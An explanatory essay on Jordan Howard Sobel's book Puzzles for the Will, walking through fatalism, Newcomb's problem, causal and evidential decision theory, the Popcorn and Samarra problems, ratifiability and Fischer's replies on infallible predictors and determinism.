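# Jordan Howard Sobel's Puzzles for the Will: Newcomb's Problem, the Samarra Problem and Rational Choice

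## What is Puzzles for the Will, and what does a reader need to know first?

*Puzzles for the Will* (1998) is a book by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel (1929–2010) about free will and rational choice. Its subtitle, *Fatalism, Newcomb and Samarra, Determinism and Omniscience*, lists the puzzles. Logic alone might settle what we will do, someone might have already predicted it, earlier causes might have fixed it, or God might have always known it. Sobel asks how much choice we would have in each case, and what it would be rational to choose if we had any.

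*Puzzles for the Will* is a short but difficult book. In a review, Colgan (1998) warned that readers need a strong background in symbolic logic, and noted that Sobel leaves the development of one lemma to "the interested reader". The main ideas are easier to follow than this suggests, once a reader knows a few pieces of decision theory.

### Sobel's career and the origins of the book

Sobel received his doctorate from the University of Michigan in 1961 with the dissertation *What If Everyone Did That?*, and taught at the University of Toronto from 1969 until he retired in 1995 (Rabinowicz's obituary, *In memoriam*, 2010). Philosophers of religion know him for *Logic and Theism* (2004), a long examination of arguments for and against belief in God. In decision theory, he helped develop causal decision theory in the 1970s and early 1980s, along with Allan Gibbard, William Harper, David Lewis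 and Brian Skyrms. On that view, a rational agent picks the act whose expected effects are best.

Sobel set out his own version in *Probability, Chance and Choice: A Theory of Rational Agency*, a book-length treatise that he wrote in 1978, revised in 1980 and never published. Rabinowicz calls the manuscript "difficult and challenging" and recommends studying it closely. Most readers instead have *Taking Chances* (1994), a collection of Sobel's essays on rational choice, including work on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma.

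By 1998 Sobel had finished his most intensive work on causal decision theory, and in *Puzzles for the Will* he brought rational choice together with the older problem of free will. He had worked on much of the material for decades. He published a paper on Michael Dummett's treatment of fatalism in 1966. In *Determinism: A small point* (1975), he argued that the usual argument from determinism to the conclusion that we never control what determines our actions is defective. The book's second chapter has the same title as his 1984 article in the *Dalhousie Review*, *Predicted Choices*.

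### The four chapters

Chapter 1 deals with logical fatalism, the doctrine that we have no choice about anything "as a matter of pure logic broadly understood" (Sobel, quoted in Berkovski's *Logical fatalism and causal nihilism*). Sobel thinks every version of the doctrine fails. According to John Martin Fischer's long critical notice of the book (2001), Sobel objects that the fatalist tries to get something from nothing.

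Chapter 2 is about predicted choices. An agent is sure, or nearly sure, that someone has correctly predicted what he will do, but he does not know what the prediction is. Sobel divides the discussion into a "First Day" and a "Second Day". He argues that the agent should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that there is no rational choice in the Samarra problem, in which Death has probably foreseen where the agent will be and waits there.

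Chapter 3, on free will and determinism, is by far the longest, and Fischer regards it as in many respects the heart of the book. Sobel holds that some varieties of determinism exclude free will and others do not. His answer depends heavily on ancient causes, the doctrine that for any time, however remote, every event has a cause that occurred before that time. Colgan reports that Sobel admits to being a libertarian, which in this debate means someone who believes that we have free will and that any determinism incompatible with it is false.

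The last chapter, "Newcomb Dēnŭō, Omniscience, and 'Choiceless Freedom'" (*dēnŭō* is Latin for "anew"), is a lightly revised version of Sobel's critical notice of Fischer's *The Metaphysics of Free Will* (1994). Sobel and Fischer disagree about what to do when the predictor could not be wrong, whether God's foreknowledge would take away our freedom, and whether people can be responsible for what they do if they could not have done otherwise.

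### An example from chapter 1: the idle argument

One section of the first chapter discusses an "idle argument", which Sobel gives the motto "It makes no difference what we do". In the ancient version, you are sick. If you are going to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor. If you are not, the doctor cannot help. Either way, there is no point in going. *'Idle Argument' Essay* (2005) states the first premise in general form: if an event will occur, it will occur whether or not you perform the related action.

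According to Fischer, Sobel thinks arguments of this family rest on an ambiguity of scope or mood, which he calls "amphiboly". Once such an argument is spelled out carefully, either the conclusion does not follow or a premise is not true.

The fatalist's argument about the doctor relies on an ambiguity of mood in the sentence "you will recover whether or not you see a doctor". In the indicative mood, it may mean only that you will in fact recover, which is trivially true if you will. But you may recover *because* you will see a doctor, so nothing follows about what would happen if you stayed at home. In the subjunctive mood, it means that you would recover even if you didn't see a doctor. That would be a reason to stay at home, but it is false for an illness that only a doctor can cure. The fatalist needs the indicative reading to make the premise true and the subjunctive reading to reach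 the conclusion.

The scope of the word "necessarily" can be ambiguous. It is necessary that if you will recover, then you will recover, but it does not follow that if you will recover, your recovery is necessary. *Fatalism*, an introductory text on these arguments, describes this step as an illicit inference from a proposition's truth to its necessity.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus had already given a similar reply. As Berkovski restates it, if the outcome is fated, it is fated together with its ordinary causes, which may include the visit to the doctor. Berkovski adds that the argument's wording raises further difficulties, and points to Sobel's discussion of whether the wording should cover whatever happens at present or only the case where the supposed cause is absent.

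Fischer accepts the diagnosis but thinks Sobel goes too far in one respect. In a passage Fischer quotes, Sobel contends that nobody can consistently find fatalism horrible or comforting, since fatalists themselves hold that it could not be false. Fischer replies that on some views God exists necessarily if at all, yet people care a great deal whether God exists. This reply seems right, and it does not affect the case against fatalism.

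Bledin explains the error differently in *Fatalism and the Logic of Unconditionals*. Bledin moves the story to London during an air raid, where the fatalist advises you to finish your supper because precautions are wasted if you are going to be killed and unnecessary if you are not. Bledin grants both claims, and even that "whether or not you are going to be killed, you're better off staying". But Bledin argues that the fatalist is wrong to drop the "whether or not" clause, because what is better for you depends on your information, and you do not know whether you will be killed.

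For example, suppose that a large bomb, a small bomb and no bomb are equally likely. The large bomb kills you wherever you are, and the small one kills you only if you stay where you are. Count survival as 100, death as −100 and the bother of taking shelter as −1. The expected value of taking shelter is then (−101 + 99 + 99) ÷ 3, or about 32, and the expected value of staying is (−100 − 100 + 100) ÷ 3, or about −33.

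The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem also has an "either way" form. It relies on dominance. One act dominates another if it does better in every possible state of the world, provided the choice cannot affect which state holds. The fatalist at supper divides the future into "killed" and "not killed", and the choice does affect which of those happens, whereas it cannot affect the contents of a box that someone filled yesterday.

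### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. You face two boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before you choose, a predictor in whom you have enormous confidence guesses what you will do. It puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves the box empty if it predicts that you will take both.

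| | The million is in the opaque box | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| **Take the opaque box only** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1 million, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000.

Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a conflict between dominance and the principle of maximising expected utility. According to Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986), Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that the conflict was between two conceptions of expected utility, and Gibbard and Harper developed the idea in 1978. Sobel thought this an improvement. He argued that, on this view, the important point is that the evidential and causal conceptions recommend different acts, and the dominance of two-boxing is incidental.

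### Two ways of calculating

Evidential decision theory is the view that a rational agent picks the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. The version Sobel had in mind was Richard Jeffrey's, and its formula is:

Evidential value of A = Σ P(w given A) × V(w)

Here *w* is a possible world, a complete way things might turn out, and V(w) is how much the agent values it. P(w given A) is the probability of that world supposing the agent does A, which Jeffrey defines as the probability of *w* and A together divided by the probability of A. Σ means to add up the results for all the worlds.

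Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever choice people make, and the agent values every dollar equally.

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

One box wins by $979,000. The reason is that taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there.

The causal theorist objects to the use of evidence of this kind. In the summary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the probabilities in an expected utility should depend on the option causally, and not merely evidentially. Sobel's formula, which Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, takes from his papers of 1986 and 1989, is:

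Causal value of A = Σ Cr(A □→ w) × V(w)

Cr stands for credence, the agent's degree of belief. The conditional A □→ B, which Sobel calls "causal" or "practical", is true in two kinds of case. In one, B is already so and would remain so if the agent did A. In the other, B is not so, but would come about as a causal consequence of A if the agent did A. (Sobel wanted a more general formula for cases where it is a matter of chance what an act would lead to. Newcomb's problem does not need it, because the boxes are already filled.)

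Taking one box or two would not affect whether the million is in the box. Your credence that it is there, which we can call *c*, is therefore the same in both calculations.

- One box: *c* × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: *c* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *c*) × $1,000 = *c* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes has the higher expected value by exactly $1,000, whatever *c* is. An agent who is certain of taking one box has a credence of 0.99 in the million, so the expected values are $990,000 for one box and $991,000 for both. An agent who is certain of taking both has a credence of 0.01, so the values are $10,000 and $11,000. The predictor's reliability affects how much the agent expects to get, but not which act has the higher value.

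### Is Sobel's formula sound?

In his obituary of Sobel, Rabinowicz writes that the theory behind this calculation, Sobel's version of causal decision theory, "still seems to me unsurpassed". He places it on a par with the work of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms and, more recently, James Joyce. Rabinowicz was a friend of Sobel's, but also a specialist who had corresponded with him about the theory since the early 1980s and had published a comparison of Sobel's version with Lewis's.

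Schwarz is much less impressed, and objects to the words "as a causal consequence" in Sobel's conditional. Other causal theorists use an ordinary counterfactual conditional: if the agent did A, then *w* would be the case. Sobel's wording adds a requirement. If it excludes no worlds that the ordinary counterfactual lets in, it is redundant, and Sobel's theory is the familiar theory of Stalnaker, Gibbard and Harper. If it excludes some, their weights drop out of the sum and nothing replaces them. The remaining weights then add up to less than one, and the value of the act shrinks towards zero for no good reason. Schwarz imagines an agent who cares only about doing A, and who gives every world where A happens a value of 1 and every other world 0. The expected value of doing A should be 1, but the missing weights make it less.

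The formula might leave out nearly everything, because a whole world includes its entire past, and no present act causes the past. Taken strictly, the requirement means that no unrealised world is ever a causal consequence of an act, so the formula counts only worlds in which the agent actually does A. An agent who is 90 per cent sure of taking 50 cents when a dollar is on offer would then value the 50 cents at 45 cents and the dollar at 10 cents. (Schwarz gives 40 cents instead of 45, which doesn't affect the point.) Schwarz calls this result "crazy" and doubts that Sobel meant it.

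There is some support for the requirement in an example Schwarz borrows from Cian Dorr. Frank has spent his life defending a true theory of the deterministic laws of nature, and is deciding whether to give $1,000 to charity. He is fairly sure he won't. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, if Frank did something other than what he will actually do, the past would be the same but the laws would be slightly different. So if he gave the money, he would have devoted his life to a mistake. This seems to give him a reason not to donate, but obviously a bad one. The reason disappears if we apply Sobel's conditional to particular outcomes instead of whole worlds, because the donation would not *cause* the theory to be false.

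But the repair helps only a little. Suppose Frank must affirm or deny the theory to Tim, who will believe whatever he hears, and Frank wants Tim to believe the truth. On Lewis's account, if Frank denied the theory, it would be false, and his denial would cause Tim to have a true belief. So Frank ought to deny a theory he knows to be true. The outcome version also gives no weight to a simple wish to speak the truth, since Frank's saying something does not cause it to be true.

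Schwarz guesses that Sobel never meant to strengthen the ordinary conditional, and believed that "if I did this, that would happen" already has a causal reading in English. On that interpretation the requirement is redundant, and the Newcomb calculation stands. The strict reading would ruin the calculation, because it would favour two boxes only for agents who were already about 99 per cent sure of taking both. For an agent who is 90 per cent sure of taking one box, the strict formula gives one box a value of 0.9 × $990,000, or $891,000, and both boxes a value of 0.1 × $11,000, or $1,100.

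## Why take both boxes, and why is there no rational choice in the Samarra problem?

In every case in "Predicted Choices", the second chapter of *Puzzles for the Will*, the agent is sure, or nearly sure, that whatever he does, "it has already been predicted that he will do it" (Sobel, quoted by Fischer). Fischer reports Sobel's conclusions about Newcomb's problem and the Samarra problem but gives little of his reasoning. Sobel's earlier papers give more of it.

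### The argument for taking both boxes

Fischer sets out the argument for two boxes by supposing each of the two possible predictions in turn.

1. The predictor has already made its guess, so the million is either in the opaque box or not.
2. Suppose it is there. You would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one.
3. Suppose it is not there. You would again get $1,000 more by taking both.
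4. Your choice has no effect on which supposition is true.
5. So you would be $1,000 better off taking both boxes, whatever the predictor guessed.

The second and third steps are claims about what would happen if you took one box or two, with the past held fixed. Terence Horgan objected in 1981 that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking counterfactuals, in which the past would have been different if the present act had been different. On this reading, if you took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it and you would get the million. David Lewis thought we should hold the past fixed here, as we usually do.

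Fischer regards this dispute as a standoff and offers an argument that avoids such conditionals. You can only do things that continue the past that actually happened. If that past includes a full box, every future open to you includes a full box, and the best of those futures is the one where you take both. The same goes for an empty box. (Fischer limits this argument to predictors that could be wrong.)

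Fischer's argument seems better than the one it replaces, but it won't persuade a committed one-boxer. An evidential theorist can agree that nobody can change the past, but reply that you don't know what that past is, and that your choice is the best evidence about it you will get before the box opens.

### Why are one-boxers richer?

One-boxers usually add that people who take one box nearly always leave far richer than people who take both. This objection is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after the title of a 1981 paper by Lewis.

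The causal theorist answers that the comparison is unfair because the two groups faced different boxes. Nearly all the one-boxers had a full box, and nearly all the two-boxers had an empty one. Whether the box is full or empty, people who take both get $1,000 more than people who take only that box. The typical two-boxer gets little because the predictor expected them to take both, and they would have got nothing if they had left the $1,000 behind.

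Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* describes a game show whose producers predict contestants' choices by using bots to analyse their social media accounts. The bots are right only 51 per cent of the time, and the guaranteed prize is $10,000. One-boxers still average $510,000 and two-boxers $500,000, so an evidential theorist should leave the $10,000 behind. Gallow thinks it is obvious that you should take both prizes, and accepts that you should sometimes be sorry to learn that you are choosing rationally.

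Other examples are less comfortable for the causal theorist. In Elga's dialogue *Newcomb University*, a network predicts whether you will touch an electrical outlet and controls what the outlet does. If it predicted that you would, you get a shock for touching the outlet and a worse shock for not touching it. If it predicted that you wouldn't, you hear a nice melody when you touch the outlet, and otherwise nothing happens. Touching is better either way. But if the network predicts well, people who touch the outlet nearly always get a shock, and people who leave it alone nearly always get nothing.

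The causal theorist can explain why the two groups get different results, but that does not refute someone who thinks average results are the right test of a way of choosing. Sobel's best response to that person is a case where the same test gives advice that is much harder to accept.

### The Popcorn Problem

Sobel used the Popcorn Problem in his 1986 paper to show that the causal theorist's case does not depend on dominance.

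You are in a cinema and want popcorn very much, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the cinema flashes the word "POPCORN" on the screen, too quickly for anyone to notice consciously, when and only when popcorn is available. You are suggestible, and you are nearly sure that you will go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences you. So your going would be a nearly certain sign that there is popcorn.

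Sobel ranks the outcomes only as very good, very bad, bad and so-so. The numbers below are illustrations and are not his.

| | There is popcorn | There is no popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| **Go** | 10 | −10 |
| **Stay** | −2 | 0 |

Neither act dominates the other. Going is better if there is popcorn, and staying is better if there isn't.

Suppose you think it 2 per cent likely that you will go. If you go, the probability of popcorn is 0.99, and if you stay, it is 0.01. The overall probability of popcorn is then 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. An evidential theorist uses the probabilities conditional on each act:

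- Go: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−10) = 9.8
- Stay: 0.01 × (−2) + 0.99 × 0 = −0.02

A causal theorist uses the overall probability for both acts, because walking to the lobby does not put popcorn there:

- Go: 0.03 × 10 + 0.97 × (−10) = −9.4
- Stay: 0.03 × (−2) + 0.97 × 0 = −0.06

So evidential reasoning implies that you should go out for popcorn even though you are 97 per cent sure there is none. The argument from results also supports going, since people in your position who go nearly always come back with popcorn. Sobel thinks you should clearly stay in your seat.

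Ellery Eells's defence of evidential theory might seem to help. He argued that a rational agent observes his own deliberation. The agent calculates, leans towards an act, treats that leaning as evidence (a "metatickle") and calculates again, until the results stop changing. By then the act gives no further evidence about states it doesn't cause, so evidential and causal theorists should agree.

Sobel grants Eells the claim about independence but argues that the defence still fails. Because the first calculation favours going, the agent becomes more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn. Each later calculation favours going more strongly, until he is nearly certain that there is popcorn whether or not he goes. Going is then no longer evidence of popcorn, but the agent has reached the wrong answer.

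A defender of Eells could reply that a leaning produced by arithmetic is no sign that a word has flashed on a screen. That seems fair for the subliminal signal, but the reply doesn't work for another version Sobel mentions, in which the manager is a very reliable predictor who stocks popcorn only when he expects people to buy it. That manager could have foreseen the arithmetic too. Sobel later argued in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles* (1991) that even ideal evidential and causal reasoners would act differently in some problems without dominance, and would *hope* for different things in some problems where the act is someone else's or where there is no act at all.

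With these numbers, a causal theorist in Popcorn should stay only if he starts out less than about 45 per cent confident that he will go. If he starts out more confident, he should think popcorn likely enough to be worth the walk. Sobel avoids this difficulty by stipulating that the agent is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

### Ratifiability as a repair

Richard Jeffrey tried to improve his evidential theory, which Sobel was criticising, with the idea of a ratifiable choice. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks at least as good as its alternatives once you suppose that you have made it. Jeffrey's slogan was "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen". The test separates the decision from the act by having you suppose that you have made a final decision, then compare the news value of carrying it out with that of doing something else.

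In Newcomb's problem, this gives the causal theorist's answer, which is to take both boxes. Suppose you have decided to take one box. You are now nearly sure that the million is there. If a last-minute slip would tell you nothing more about the prediction, taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. So one-boxing is not ratifiable, and by the same reasoning two-boxing is.

Jeffrey gave up the idea because of an example from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess. Each serves four years if both confess and one year if neither does. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten years. Confessing dominates, and it is normally the ratifiable choice. But suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other as well. Then if a prisoner who has decided to confess learns that he won't, he has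 evidence that his partner won't either. This makes not confessing the ratifiable choice instead.

Sobel thought this example possible but far-fetched. A change of mind does not count as a slip, so the slip has to come from something like a stroke or a drug, and it is hard to see why both prisoners would suffer it together. His own objection uses popcorn:

- **Suppose you have decided to go.** You are nearly sure that there is popcorn. If you failed to go, it would be because a truck hit you or something of the kind, which has nothing to do with popcorn. Going is worth 9.8 and staying about −2, so going is ratifiable.
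- **Suppose you have decided to stay.** If you then found yourself walking to the lobby, the likeliest explanation would be that the signal had overcome your decision. Going would be excellent news, worth 9.8 against about 0, so staying is not ratifiable.

By Jeffrey's test, then, the only acceptable choice is to go for popcorn you are nearly sure is not there. Sobel's objection is stronger than van Fraassen's because it does not depend on a strange coincidence.

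Sobel rejected ratifiability as a substitute for causal reasoning, but a causal theorist can still apply the test to causal expected values. His later use of it to reach his conclusion about Samarra is therefore consistent with that rejection. Someone who has decided to stay in his seat is 99 per cent sure that there is no popcorn, and going would not create any, so staying easily passes this version of the test.

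### The Samarra problem

The Samarra problem takes its name from a story in Somerset Maugham's play *Sheppey*, which John O'Hara placed at the front of his novel *Appointment in Samarra* (1934). A merchant's servant meets Death in the market in Baghdad and thinks she makes a threatening gesture. He borrows a horse and flees to Samarra. When the merchant complains to Death, she explains that she was only surprised to see the servant in Baghdad, because she had an appointment with him that night in Samarra. Sobel covers O'Hara's use of the story in a section of the chapter's appendix, next to one on *Oedipus Rex*.

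The servant in the story knows nothing about the appointment, so it is sensible for him to run. The story becomes a puzzle about rational choice only if the agent knows how Death works. In Gibbard and Harper's Death in Damascus (1978), Death tells a man in Damascus that he is coming for him tomorrow, and the man must decide whether to stay or ride to Aleppo. He knows that Death has an appointment book, which someone wrote weeks ago using highly reliable predictions, and that he will die if and only if he is in the city it names. Whichever city he chooses, his being there is strong evidence that Death is there too.

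Take a version with Baghdad and Samarra, and suppose that the prediction is right 99 per cent of the time. Let *x* be the agent's credence that he will go to Samarra. The probability that Death is in Samarra is then:

0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.98*x*

Since this is also the agent's estimate of his chance of surviving in Baghdad, the two options compare as follows.

| Credence in going to Samarra | Estimated chance of survival in Samarra | Estimated chance of survival in Baghdad |
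|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.696 | 0.304 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

An agent who expects to stay in Baghdad should want to go to Samarra. As he becomes convinced that he will go to Samarra, he should want to stay in Baghdad. The options tie only when *x* is exactly 0.5. (Evidential theorists have no such trouble. Each act gives the same bad news, a 1 per cent chance of survival, so they are indifferent.)

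According to Fischer, Sobel concludes that there is no rational choice in the Samarra problem, because the agent could not ratify any choice on reflection. This is stronger than saying that both choices are equally good. An agent who has settled on either city has an excellent reason to change his mind, whereas an agent who has settled on two boxes in Newcomb's problem may regret the prediction but has no reason to switch.

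The conclusion depends on the assumption that a rational choice must be stable as well as best in the agent's present view. Sobel had discussed this assumption in *Maximization, Stability of Decision, and Actions in Accordance with Reason* (1990). He noted that theorists disagree about whether the relevant beliefs are those the agent has just before he acts or those he has as he acts, and about how much weight to give to maximising expected utility and to the stability of the decision. The Samarra problem illustrates both disagreements. An agent with a credence of 0.3 in going to Samarra maximises his expected utility by going. By the time he goes, he is certain that he is going, and Baghdad looks far better to him.

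### Does a rational choice have to be stable?

Some causal theorists deny that a rational choice must be stable. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, considers a problem with three options, only one of them ratifiable, where an agent's credences may favour one of the other two. He thinks the agent should do what his credences favour, and that remaining happy with the choice is pleasant but not required. Rabinowicz once thought that an option's stability gave an agent at least some reason to choose it, but later decided that it gave none. On this view, the agent with a credence of 0.3 has a perfectly rational choice, which is to go to Samarra.

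The advice to go to Samarra no longer holds once the agent decides to follow it. Gallow finds it disturbing that this is so predictable. The agent knew all along that deciding on Samarra would be evidence that Death was there, so a good theory should have taken that into account before recommending Samarra.

Brian Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce think that deliberation should take it into account and settle at the tie. The agent works out which city looks better and becomes somewhat more confident that he will go there. He then recalculates the expected values with his new credence, and repeats this until neither city looks better. Joyce compares someone who acts on his first calculation to a blackjack player who takes another card without looking at his face-down card.

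In an appendix to Harper (2022), *Decision Dynamics and Rational Choice*, Skyrms proves that this process reaches the tie in problems of this type, provided that the agent's credence changes smoothly and always moves towards the option that currently looks better. If it moves in jumps, it may keep overshooting the tie forever. For example, an agent who becomes certain of whichever city looks better will alternate between credences of 1 and 0. Skyrms shows that the agent will still reach the tie if he makes smaller jumps each time he notices that he has gone round in a circle.

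They disagree about what the agent may do when he gets there. Arntzenius tentatively limits decision theory to judging the agent's *credences* about his acts, so he doesn't say which city to choose. Joyce holds that the agent may pick either city, since both now maximise expected utility given all the information he has. If the agent picks Samarra, he will wish he had picked Baghdad. But Joyce argues that this regret will depend on a belief the agent doesn't yet have, and that his choice only needs to be best given what he knows when he makes it. Sobel requires the choice to look best on the supposition that the agent has made it, and no act in the Samarra problem can meet that standard.

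Arif Ahmed raised a serious objection to Joyce's position in 2014. Suppose the agent can pay a small fee to let a fair coin choose the city. Death can't foresee the toss, so people who pay survive about half the time, while those who pick for themselves nearly always die. Yet at the tie the agent thinks he has a one-half chance of surviving in either city, so on causal theory he should refuse the coin at any price. Ahmed calls this advice absurd. Joyce replies that the agent would be paying for something he already has. If Death never errs, picking the other city would certainly save him, although he can't know which city that is until he has picked.

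This is the causal answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" again, with lives in place of money. It is harder to accept here because the agent who refuses the coin saves only a small fee, while the two-boxer in Newcomb's problem gets $1,000 that he would otherwise have lost. Harper, who had long defended ratifiability, is now inclined to give it up because of Joyce's arguments, but says he would still be unwilling to pick either city against a perfect predictor. Joyce does think the agent should pay if he gets the offer before he faces the choice and Death has predicted whether he will accept it, because paying then prevents him from ever having to pick.

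Gallow accepts that an unratifiable act can be rational, and proposes choosing by how much better or worse each act is than its alternative, supposing you do it. You should prefer the act with the better result. In the 99 per cent example, each city lowers your chance of survival by 0.98 compared with the other, so you may go to either. But Death may be better at predicting one act than the other. In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, Death is in Damascus with probability 0.9 if you go there, and in Aleppo with probability 0.6 if you go there. If survival is worth 10, choosing Damascus does worse than the alternative by 8, and choosing Aleppo does worse by only 2. Gallow therefore recommends Aleppo. This seems right, but Sobel's standard cannot give this answer because neither choice is ratifiable.

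Schwarz's position is probably the closest to Sobel's, since he also thinks that causal theorists should require ratifiability. When no act passes the test, he says, the agent should be undecided, in a stable state where no option looks better than remaining undecided. But the agent still has to spend the night somewhere, and this advice about his state of mind doesn't tell him where.

The same problem arises without Death in "Newcomb insurance", a variant discussed by Ahmed in which the agent can also bet on whether the predictor was right. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) examines this case. Once the agent tentatively decides to take one box, he expects to be a one-boxer, and taking both boxes while betting that the predictor was wrong becomes the better plan. The paper cites a proposal by Spencer and Wells (2019) to disallow decision rules that rely on quantities to which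 the agent lacks "stable access", such as causal expected utility in this case. It also raises the question of whether the instability makes Newcomb insurance impossible to set up by ordinary means. That response would be less promising for the Samarra problem, which does not need an extraordinary predictor. Even if Death were right only 60 per cent of the time, an agent who settled on either city would still have reason to prefer the other.

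## Is it still a choice if the predictor cannot be wrong or the act is determined?

The predictors in the last section were very reliable but could have made a mistake. Sobel and Fischer disagree about what to do when a mistake is impossible. Their dispute starts from the principle behind Fischer's argument for taking both boxes, that an agent can do only what extends the actual past. Fischer adds that only reasons found in futures that are open in this sense are relevant to deliberation.

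Fischer distinguishes an inerrant predictor, which is never wrong but could have been, from an infallible predictor, which could not be wrong. The difference affects which futures are open to you.

| What the predictor did | Open futures, inerrant predictor | Open futures, infallible predictor |
|---|---|---|
| **Filled the opaque box** | Take one box for $1,000,000, or both for $1,001,000 | Take one box for $1,000,000 |
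| **Left it empty** | Take one box for $0, or both for $1,000 | Take both boxes for $1,000 |

Dominance still favours taking both boxes when the predictor is inerrant, meaning that it never errs but could. The argument doesn't apply when the predictor is infallible, meaning that it cannot err, because each prediction then allows only one possible outcome and leaves no alternatives to compare.

Fischer concludes that it is then rational to take one box. You don't know which row you are in, so for all you know you can take one box, and no dominance argument counts against doing so. You would be far better off in the future where you take one box than in the future where you take both.

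### Sobel's two objections

Sobel agrees with Fischer about inerrant predictors, but he calls Fischer's view of infallible ones "doubly strange". Fischer quotes the passage from *Puzzles for the Will*. (Sobel had already devoted an article to the subject, *Infallible predictors* (1988).)

Sobel first objects that an agent who is sure that only one act is open to him has nothing to decide. He imagines being sure that exactly one of two doors is sealed shut, with a prize behind each. He can wonder which door he will leave by and hope that it leads to the better prize, but he can't deliberate about which one to use.

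The second objection is that Fischer's own principle doesn't favour taking only one box. If the agent can do only one thing, then whatever he does is the best thing he can do, so it is rational by default.

Fischer replies that you can *make* a choice without *having* a choice. Having a choice requires more than one open future, but to make one you only need to consider your reasons and settle on an act, which you can do as long as you don't know which future is open. He grants that Sobel may be unable to deliberate about which door to leave by, but thinks Sobel could still deliberate about which door to *choose*. Fischer admits this departs from common sense. Sobel expressed "extreme skepticism" about the whole project of explaining deliberation without real alternatives.

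The door example seems to help Fischer more than Sobel. If you don't know which door is sealed, it makes sense to try the one with the better prize. But an infallible predictor of your choices rules out even trying the other door, so the example does not closely match the disputed case.

Fischer is less convincing on the second objection. He compares the future where you take one box with the future where you take both, but one of them does not extend the actual past, so by his own principle it should supply no reasons. He can reply that you don't know which one to exclude, but you are just as ignorant about the past when the predictor is inerrant, and in that case he has you consider each possible past separately. If you do the same here, you should take one box if the predictor foresaw one and both if it foresaw both, which is Sobel's point. Comparing the two futures directly is what an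 evidential theorist would do with any reliable predictor.

### Carlson's criticism

Fischer's case for taking both boxes against an inerrant predictor has also met resistance. Fischer says that it works even if backtracking counterfactuals are true, and Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, argues that it does not. In outline, Carlson's argument is this:

1. If you took one box, the predictor would have filled it. If you took both, the predictor would have left it empty.
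2. You can do either.
3. If you can do something, you can reach the world that would be actual if you did it.
4. So you can reach a world where the box is full and a world where it is empty.

Only one of those worlds shares the actual past, so the conclusion contradicts Fischer's principle.

Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem*, rejects the third step. He imagines that an encounter with a snake in his youth has left him unable to bring himself to pick one up. If he were to pick up a snake now, that would show the encounter had never happened, but it doesn't follow that he can reach a world in which it never happened.

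The snake case is a good example of a true backtracking counterfactual that gives nobody power over the past. But the third step is about acts that an agent *can* do, and Fischer cannot pick up the snake. For acts the agent can do, Fischer has to make the odder claim that you can take both boxes in a world that shares the actual past, even though that may not be the world that would be actual if you took both. This is consistent, but a one-boxer who believes in backtracking could reasonably ask why he should base his decision on a world that would not result from it.

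### Is certainty enough?

Infallibility in Fischer's sense is easily confused with a weaker condition, your being certain that the predictor is right. Ahmed (2015), in *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem*, argues that letting this certainty affect your choice is irrational, and that the temptation to do so comes from a well-documented cognitive illusion. Ahmed calls a predictor "infallible" if it is certainly correct in fact, even if it could have been wrong. In Fischer's terms such a predictor may be merely inerrant, so Ahmed's conclusion does not refute Fischer's.

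The standard calculations support Ahmed. If confidence in the predictor rises from 99.99 per cent to certainty, the value an evidential theorist assigns to taking one box rises by only $100, from $999,900 to $1,000,000. A causal theorist still values taking both boxes at $1,000 more than taking one, so neither theorist has any reason to switch.

### Does determinism leave room for free will?

In chapter 3, Sobel turns from predictors to causes and asks whether free will is compatible with determinism. He uses "free will" to mean the capacity to choose, and therefore do, something other than what you will in fact do. Fischer sums up Sobel's answer as "Yes and No", because it depends on the kind of determinism.

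Determinists agree that earlier causes determine every event, but they can disagree about what would have been different if you had chosen differently. In fixed-past determinism, the past up to the time of your choice would have been the same whatever you chose, while in fixed-laws determinism, the laws of nature would have been the same.

Sobel argues that there is no free will if the past and the laws are both fixed and every event also has ancient causes. Suppose that you will stay at home tonight. A simplified version of the argument is:

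1. Some state of the world a century ago, together with the laws, guarantees that you stay at home.
2. If you chose to go out, that state would still have obtained.
3. If you chose to go out, the laws would still have been the same.
4. So if you chose to go out, you would stay at home anyway.

So you cannot go out by choosing to. Fischer admires this argument because it deals only with what would happen if you chose differently. Peter van Inwagen, a leading defender of the view that determinism excludes free will, had claimed that any valid argument for that view must rely on a principle that transfers necessity from the past and the laws of nature to our acts. Fischer thinks Sobel's argument decisively refutes that claim.

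A determinist who wants to keep free will can reject one of the premises. On Lewis's account of counterfactuals, for example, the third premise is false because the laws would have been slightly different if the agent had acted otherwise. Sobel answers "yes" by giving up ancient causes.

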